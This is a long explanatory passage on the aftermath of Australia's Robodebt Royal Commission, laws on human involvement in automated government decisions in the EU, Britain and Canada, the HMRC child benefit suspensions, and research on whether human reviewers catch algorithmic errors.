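Most of the recommendations needed no legislation, as Hamilton (2023) pointed out in a note published by the federal parliament. That made them quicker to adopt, but a later government could also drop an administrative rule more easily than a statute.

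### Fifty-six or fifty-seven recommendations

Official documents and press reports differ on whether the Royal Commission made 56 or 57 recommendations. The Royal Commission's own list has 57, but the last is unnumbered. It calls for repealing section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts cabinet documents from disclosure. The Royal Commission wanted these documents to stay confidential only where there was an identifiable public interest reason.

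The government counts the proposed repeal of section 34 as a "closing observation", not a recommendation. This let it announce in November 2023 that it accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations, while refusing to repeal the section. It argued that ministers need to speak frankly in cabinet and then present a united front. By the Royal Commission's count, the government rejected one of 57 recommendations. The repeal matters because section 34 protects documents like the proposal that misled cabinet in 2015.

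The government accepted 49 of the 56 outright. It accepted seven in principle, which meant that it agreed with the aim but preferred another method or wanted more time:

- a reference group to report on the experience of people receiving income support;
- more face-to-face service for vulnerable people;
- more social workers;
- full legal advice attached to budget proposals;
- a six-year limit on court action to recover welfare debts;
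- oversight by an agency's legal division of its responses to the Ombudsman;
- a full review of how the government divides work within the social services portfolio.

In some of these cases the government had a reasonable objection. It preferred to give ministers clear summaries of legal issues because they would be easier to use than whole opinions. But summaries are also easier to slant, and the problem in 2015 was what officials chose to pass on. The government also argued that a legal division should not oversee a response to the Ombudsman if the division's own work was under investigation. It promised instead that nobody directly involved in the matter would lead the response, which is arguably a stronger safeguard.

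The government accepted both recommendations on automation outright, but its commitment was weaker than "accepted" suggests. The Royal Commission had used the word "consider" for the legal framework and the audit body, and "should" for the three safeguards. The government replied that it would consider opportunities for legislation, "which will include consideration of" review and transparency, so it undertook only to consider the safeguards too. Carney argues that the Royal Commission chose its firmer wording deliberately and that the government should adopt recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 exactly as drafted, at least in welfare. In the introduction to its response, the government was more definite and referred to a commitment to develop the framework. As part of separate privacy reforms, it also promised a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made.

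### The referrals

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. It sent six people's cases to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had opened days earlier, and recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal proceedings.

In June 2024 the anti-corruption body announced that it would not investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that an investigation "would not add value in the public interest" (The New Daily, 2024). Hundreds of people complained. The inspector who oversees it found the decision flawed because the body's commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

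A new investigation began in April 2025. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, with former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle as chief adviser (Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*). Investigators interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses, including all six people referred, and held no public hearings.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings against Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four. It decided on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. It made no new recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on the budget process and the Ombudsman.

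Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) presented the outcome as a rejection of key findings against him. The anti-corruption body described its task more narrowly, as deciding whether particular conduct was corrupt, not re-examining the whole scheme. The government has promised to release the sealed chapter, according to SBS News' *Findings of serious corruption in Robodebt Scheme but NCAA clears Morrison*.

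Disciplining public servants had been difficult, partly because some had left the service. The Royal Commission therefore recommended clarifying that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, and allowing a formal declaration against former staff who broke the rules. The government accepted this.

### Whether the lesson was to put a human in the loop

The Royal Commission's findings partly support the common view that these scandals show governments should keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what the machine produces. The Commission blamed the removal of the human element and described social security as a field in which human discretion and judgement are vital. It endorsed human oversight and, in some cases, partial automation in which a "human arbiter" (quoted in Carney) makes the final decision.

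But none of its 56 numbered recommendations requires a person to make or approve an automated decision. The closest, 18.1, would have staff consider a person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, but the system would already have raised the debt by then. In the Netherlands, officials had made the damaging decisions, so the parliamentary committees had even less reason to see a lack of human involvement as the main fault.

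There is a good case for this emphasis. Staff handled every case in the manual version of Robodebt in 2015 and still raised false debts. Honest legal advice to cabinet might have stopped the scheme before any letters went out. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed poor human judgement about what the machine could do, rather than the machine.

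Scale is another reason to check the system as a whole. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, if an officer needed 20 minutes to examine each file properly, the checks would take about 6,700 hours a week, or the work of nearly 180 full-time staff. A department under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut the 20 minutes to two. One independent expert with access to the business rules could have found the flaw that affected all the files.

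Explanations and review also give some control to the person who knows the facts best. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that people could not judge whether a Robodebt was wrong without an explanation. Erin knew when she had lost her job, but she needed to know how the department had used her annual income and to reach someone who could cancel the result.

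This approach is weak because review usually starts only when someone asks for it. Carney estimates that one in 2,000 Robodebts reached merits review, or about 400 of the 794,000 debts he counted. Publishing the rules and explaining the process might raise the number, but people who are ill, ashamed or short of money will often still pay without appealing. A competent officer who checks a case before the debt letter goes out protects these people too.

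Recommendation 17.1 also does not specify what a reviewer must be able to change. By late 2018 Arkansas had a public procedure, notices and appeals, which provided many of the safeguards in 17.1, but its nurses still could not grant the hours a person needed.

Robodebt was also unusually vulnerable to a legal challenge because it broke the law. Carney imagines a lawful future scheme that is otherwise the same, and doubts that the old institutions would have stopped it without a change of government. He thinks the reforms help individuals but do too little about systemic harm. He proposes a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints, rather than involving a person in every decision.

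He also draws on the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who argues that the recommendations left the budget pressures behind Robodebt mostly unchanged. Human Services did not control welfare policy, so it had to find savings through efficiency and compliance. Human reviewers in such a department would face the same pressure, as would the officials who decide how many to employ.

Digital rights advocates wanted a stricter rule, closer to the European right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Such a right might have covered the 2016 online system, which could raise a debt without an officer's involvement, but it would have been much harder to apply to the staff-run 2015 version.

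## Laws that require a human in automated decisions, 2018 to 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the right that Australian digital rights advocates wanted to copy. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and replaced the 1995 directive's rule on automated decisions. Since then, the EU has passed a separate law on AI, Britain has loosened its own version of Article 22, and Canada has adopted a rule whose requirements depend on how much harm a system could do. All of these rules call for a person to be involved at some point, but an agency can often comply without giving that person the power to help anyone.

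### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, counted the refusal of child benefit as a legal effect in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). It read the article as a prohibition that agencies must obey even if nobody complains.

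The 1995 rule covered only the evaluation of personal aspects, so it was unclear whether it applied to simple arithmetic. The guidelines, however, give a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an example of an automated decision made without profiling the driver. On that reading, a debt like Erin's, which a program calculated by division, would fall under Article 22. An agency could still argue that it does not, because the regulation's preamble describes such decisions as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone.

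Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies an automated profile without any actual influence on the result. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

These tests cover the power to override, competence and access to the evidence, but not how much time an official has or what happens to one who disagrees too often. Tom, the hypothetical official with ninety seconds for each debt letter, might well pass them on paper. To show that his review was nominal, someone would have to find out how often he changed a result. The Working Party told organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's risks, but that record need not show what the reviewers changed. The Dutch data protection authority later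 issued more detailed guidance on human intervention.

A government with a majority in parliament can also exempt its agencies from the prohibition by passing a law. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where the person has given explicit consent, or where EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third exception, and the preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible use.

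Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation spells out minimum safeguards only for automated decisions based on a contract or consent. These safeguards are the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same three. This helps people on benefits, but they will often have to ask for human intervention after the decision has taken effect, when the payment may already have stopped.

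Regulators can enforce Article 22 most easily when no human took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 825 million euros for automatically suspending or removing drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. If an Uber employee had clicked to approve each suspension, the regulator would have had the harder task of proving that the employee had not really reviewed the decisions.

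### When a score is itself the decision

The CJEU's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

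The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was low. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the woman who had challenged her score could claim "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the CJEU had accepted the argument that only the bank made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because SCHUFA would have been exempt and the bank had never seen the calculation.

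The court explained that phrase in another credit case in February 2025. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer.

In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that the restriction did not apply to flagged applications in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal because an official assessed each one. After the SCHUFA ruling, a regulator would also have to examine how much the official relied on the score.

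It is less certain that the parents would have won. The SCHUFA score came close to deciding the loan, whereas the Dutch score sent an application to a caseworker, who then looked for evidence. The court was also worried about the gap that arises when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it, and there is no such gap when a tax administration calculates its own scores.

The court also did not say how strong the reliance must be. If a model flags 1,000 applications and officials refuse 950 of them, they are probably drawing strongly on the score. If they refuse 600 and clear 400, the agency can cite the 400 as proof of independent judgement, although all 1,000 families may have waited weeks for their money. The ruling deals well with scores that dictate an outcome, but it gives weaker protection against scores that only determine who comes under suspicion.

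In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Its draft turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It also allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Rijo describes this as an attempt to move away from reading the article as a prohibition. The original text was still in force in October 2026. The proposal matters more to lenders and employers than to benefits agencies, because it kept the exception for decisions that a law authorises.

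### The AI Act's human overseer

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions, regardless of who built the software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the software's design. Its Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

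Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles come closer than the 2018 guidelines to giving officials real authority, because they cover the system's interface as well as the official's job description.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. People affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

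Most of the systems that caused the scandals would nevertheless have been outside the Act. It defines AI as software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging and the Arkansas flowchart were such rules. The Dutch risk model learned from examples, so it would probably count as AI. But the tax administration could still have argued that choosing which applications to check is different from evaluating eligibility.

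The Act also gives the overseer power over the system's output, but not over the benefit itself. A Dutch caseworker could already ignore a high risk score. Article 14 does not change benefit law, so it would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act as passed in 2024 set a later deadline, August 2030, for systems that public authorities already used.

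### Britain replaces the restriction

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

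Organisations may now make significant decisions by computer alone in most circumstances. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. To decide disability claims automatically, an agency will usually need both a law that requires or authorises it and a substantial public interest.

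The change is smaller for government than for business, because public bodies could already use the exception for decisions authorised by law. The new part for them is the definition in Article 22A, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use these regulations to declare that a quick sign-off is enough, or that it is not.

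The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision is therefore not automated if an official has that opportunity, even if the official never uses it.

The ICO's draft guidance is much stricter than the Act's wording. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. Their review must happen in every case and before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks do not count, and neither does entering the data. Under this standard, Arkansas could not have counted its nurses as the human involved, because the program set the hours after they entered the answers.

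The draft also leaves a gap for systems that merely apply a rule set by a human. It says these may not be making decisions, because a decision requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information. Its example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. That is sensible for payment cards, but an agency could make the same claim about income averaging, a fixed rule that officials had chosen. The ICO probably did not intend this result, since its own list of significant decisions includes working out a tax bill and refusing a benefit.

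A person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for a human to review it afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this human intervention, to distinguish it from human involvement before the decision. The reviewer should see the original facts and be able to change the outcome. The organisation has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. The four new articles do not require an agency to keep paying someone while it considers the request.

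The guidance is not yet final. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Organisations seem to need the help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

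### The child benefit suspensions

Months before the new articles took effect, a case at the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), showed that how well human review works depends heavily on what the reviewer checks. Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Most of them were still entitled to it. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

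Child benefit generally goes only to people who live in the United Kingdom, and HMRC had no reliable way to tell when a family had emigrated. The Home Office, the interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. It matched these against child benefit records and gave HMRC the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived. The records list people who intended to travel, so someone who cancelled could appear to have left.

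HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024. Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records to see whether the person was still working in Britain. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for proof of residence. It judged 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other child benefit checks.

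For the wider rollout, HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment or a senior official in charge of the scheme. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check required too much judgement for the temporary workers who replaced them. The Home Office match also went back five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began.

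People travelling to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who came under suspicion after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Someone from Belfast who flew out of a local airport and came home through Dublin could appear never to have returned, because they had not flown back into the UK. HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and in 744 of them (90%) the claimant turned out to be eligible.

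HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the latest figures to Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter of 2 September. By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, confirming about 14,400 people as eligible and finding about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. Around 100 cases were still open. Earlier totals differed partly because HMRC had found errors in its own records, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

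The 9,300 probably include some people who were entitled to the money. HMRC ended payments to those who did not reply, which reversed the burden of proof. In January about 5,600 cases were open because people had not replied, and HMRC treated them as having left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The number of people found ineligible rose from 5,000 to 9,600 the following month. Many of those who did not reply may well have emigrated, but anyone who never saw the letter would not have replied either.

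The missing PAYE check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check that autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, about 37% of the 14,400. The other 9,000 or so eligible people would probably have lost their payments even with the check, for instance because they were self-employed and did not appear in PAYE. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* puts the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning at "over 8000", which seems to leave out the people whom the later check cleared.

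HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff suspended each payment manually and interpreted the evidence before ending anyone's claim. If so, the legal restriction on solely automated decisions did not apply. The staff could presumably have left a payment running, but HMRC had postponed the check most likely to show that they should. Under the ICO's later draft, a reviewer should consider the relevant data, so the staff's involvement might not count as meaningful.

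HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and put the PAYE check back at the beginning. It also excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and gave everyone a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any money. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reported that claimants in almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, so more than half had done nothing wrong, much as before. But claimants could now keep their benefit while they answered the letter. The original suspensions had cost eligible families weeks or months of income, for which HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation by April.

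### Canada's graded rule

Canada bases its rules on the harm a system could do. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one, including rules-based software. A department therefore cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on decisions or by arguing that its program is only a formula. The directive would have covered a Canadian system like Robodebt, or one like HMRC's travel matching if a department had used it to suspend payments.

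The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The levels run from I, for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, to IV, for very serious and irreversible ones. At levels I and II, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review, explanation and approval.

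This directs human effort to the decisions where mistakes do the most harm, which is an advantage over a rule that treats every significant decision alike. But a department scores its own system, and it may regard a welfare debt as reversible because it can refund the money, even though a refund would not undo an eviction that the debt had caused.

A department can also lower a system's level by taking measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and data checks. The questionnaire produces an impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and level III begins just above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for these measures, it can take 15% off the impact score. A system that scores 55% then drops to about 47%, which is level II, and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Good data checks may justify a lower score, but they do not help a claimant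 whose situation the designers failed to foresee.

The directive requires a human decision-maker for the highest levels but does not guarantee the conditions that person works under, so an official who has to approve 300 recommendations a day still counts as the decision-maker.

Evidence on compliance is limited. Departments must publish their assessments, but by 2024 they had published fewer than two dozen. That year Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, and her colleagues released a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. Outsiders could therefore check the level, and hence the required human role, for only a small share of the systems in use. The gap does not prove that departments broke the rule in all the other cases, because some tools were older than the directive and others made no decisions about individuals. The directive is an internal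 policy rather than a statute, so the government enforces it against its own departments, and a claimant cannot sue for damages simply because a department skipped the assessment.

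## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The European and Canadian rules rely on officials to correct a computer's mistakes, but the officials first have to notice them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people usually cannot do this reliably. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for a person to oversee the results of government algorithms. The documents rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and none required an agency to find out, before adopting a tool, whether its staff could oversee it.

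Evidence from Polish job centres and a European Commission experiment supports much of his argument. A study of child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania is more encouraging and gives some idea of what reviewers need in order to do well.

### The argument from 41 policies

Twenty of the documents Green collected restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen stressed that an official must have the discretion to depart from the result, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents through news stories, academic work and his own searches, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide.

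Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions does nothing about the many high-stakes systems in which a human already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. He cites research on American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and who treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

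The usual ways to make review meaningful are to explain the system to reviewers and tell them to weigh all the evidence. In some studies Green cites, explanations led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In another, people were worse at finding a model's errors when they could see how it worked.

Much of this research concerns automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. A person may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or may follow bad advice despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. The same reviewer can show both tendencies.

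Green also thinks the task is unreasonable. An agency often adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

This objection is strong when the question is whether a defendant will miss a court date, because nobody can look up the answer. It is weaker for a calculated debt, which an officer can check against records. An officer with Erin's payslips could have seen that her Robodebt was false, even if the officer was no better at arithmetic than the computer.

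### False security and blame

Requiring review that does not work can do harm by making a faulty tool look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

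Green finds this contradictory. There is no reason to use the score if it may not change a sentence, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not make the score any more accurate.

Review also affects who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the people who chose to use such a system more responsible.

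### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would make an agency justify both the tool and the human check before using either. It has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far it can trust the algorithm, which depends on rigorous tests and on whether outsiders can inspect it. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that require little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires a great deal of discretion, people alone should decide. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

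The agency would also need evidence that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests first testing how members of the public use the tool, because that is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would monitor how officials respond to the tool, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

The second stage is public approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. Green would adapt that procedure for local government, and have state and federal agencies invite public comments as they do for new regulations.

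The first stage would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, because any test on people with irregular incomes would have exposed the fault in income averaging. The second stage looks less dependable. Arkansas consulted the public on its home care rule and then went back to using the algorithm. Requiring public approval may also do little to protect an unpopular group. During the Dutch fraud drive, some members of parliament also demanded a tough approach.

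### What Polish caseworkers changed

Polish job centres used a rules-based system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how it worked. The program took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records. A caseworker interviewed the person and chose from fixed answers to sixteen more questions. The program scored each answer from 0 to 8, added up the points and recommended a profile. People in profile II could apply for a wide range of training and subsidised work, while those in profile III could get very little.

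The caseworker made the final choice and could reject the recommendation, but this rarely happened. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites official data showing that staff changed the result in less than 1% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the figure at below 4%. The two figures may cover different periods or count changes differently.

Many caseworkers seem to have accepted the recommended profiles without finding the tool useful. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). One likely reason is that caseworkers had to justify rejecting a recommended profile but not accepting one. Changing a profile might also have achieved little, since places on the programmes were scarce. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received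 any such help.

The figures also leave out some of the influence staff had. Caseworkers sometimes chose answers to get the profile they wanted, and the official data would not count this as a change because the computer then recommended that profile. According to GISWatch, some Polish staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes such differences to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology, as well as to the limits of human attention.

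A conscientious caseworker would still have had trouble recognising a wrong profile. Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. The ministry estimated that this affected the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. A person's profile could change even though their circumstances had not. The caseworker could help that person but could not change the target shares or see them on the screen.

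The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, had set out what data it could use. The government scrapped the system in December 2019.

### Why a low override rate proves little

An override rate of 1% could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions, or that the system is so accurate that careful reviewers find almost nothing to correct.

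Suppose a computer makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether people owe a debt and gets 100 of them wrong. Officials then override 10 of the 1,000. Each override either corrects an error or creates one, so the effect on accuracy depends on how many of the 10 overridden decisions were wrong.

| Wrong decisions among the 10 overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
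| 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 108 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and officials override 10. If *k* of the overrides correct wrong decisions, the other 10 − *k* introduce new errors, leaving 110 − 2*k* in total. The officials therefore reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are justified. If they picked the 10 cases at random, they would on average correct one wrong decision and reverse nine right ones.

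If a computer makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and officials override only 10 decisions, they miss at least 90 errors. A low override rate can therefore show that review is failing, once the error rate is known. If the computer had made only 10 errors and officials had corrected exactly those, the override rate would still be 1%, but the review would be perfect.

The number of errors left also doesn't show whom they hurt. Cancelling ten false debts helps ten people, but the error count falls just as much when reviewers correctly impose ten debts the computer missed, which helps only the budget.

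To find out how well its reviewers are doing, an agency must have someone independent decide a random sample of cases again, including those the reviewers left unchanged. In the best case in the table, 90 of the 990 unchanged decisions are wrong, so an auditor who checked 110 of them would expect to find about 10 errors. Michigan rechecked old fraud findings, though not a random sample, and reversed 44% of those that had gone to an investigator.

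The Polish rate alone therefore does not prove that the review existed in name only. The staff's low opinion of the tool is better evidence, because people who find a tool useless would probably disagree with it in more than one case in 25.

In their guidance, some regulators treat officials' very frequent agreement with a computer as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a lower agreement rate would be a bad target because officials could meet it by rejecting results at random. Green adds that if a tool needs many overrides, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

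### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the data to train models that predicted how well each applicant would do. They then asked 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources to make twelve choices, each between two applicants. 460 professionals chose without help, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers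 paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

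The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians. The advice had a small effect on each choice, but the effects ran in the same direction over thousands of choices and shifted the overall result.

This explains why the Commission's summaries of the same experiment can seem to conflict, though both are true. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

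The study does not show whether people can detect a hidden bias, because the researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The warning did not protect the applicants, which makes the result in one way more worrying. But the payments rewarded picking the best performer, not being fair. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Officials who have to recover a set amount of money each year, as the Dutch benefits department did, are in a similar position.

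Gaudeul and colleagues also place their work among studies of selective reliance, which found that people followed an algorithm more readily when it supported what they already believed. One of these studies, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), examined public-sector decisions. A caseworker who expects fraud, for example, might accept a high risk score without question but look for reasons to doubt a low one.

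People may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice, but did not seem to be similarly better at accepting good advice. A benefits agency that trains its staff only to distrust the computer could therefore end up with different errors, such as rejecting correct advice.

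### The child-welfare workers who noticed

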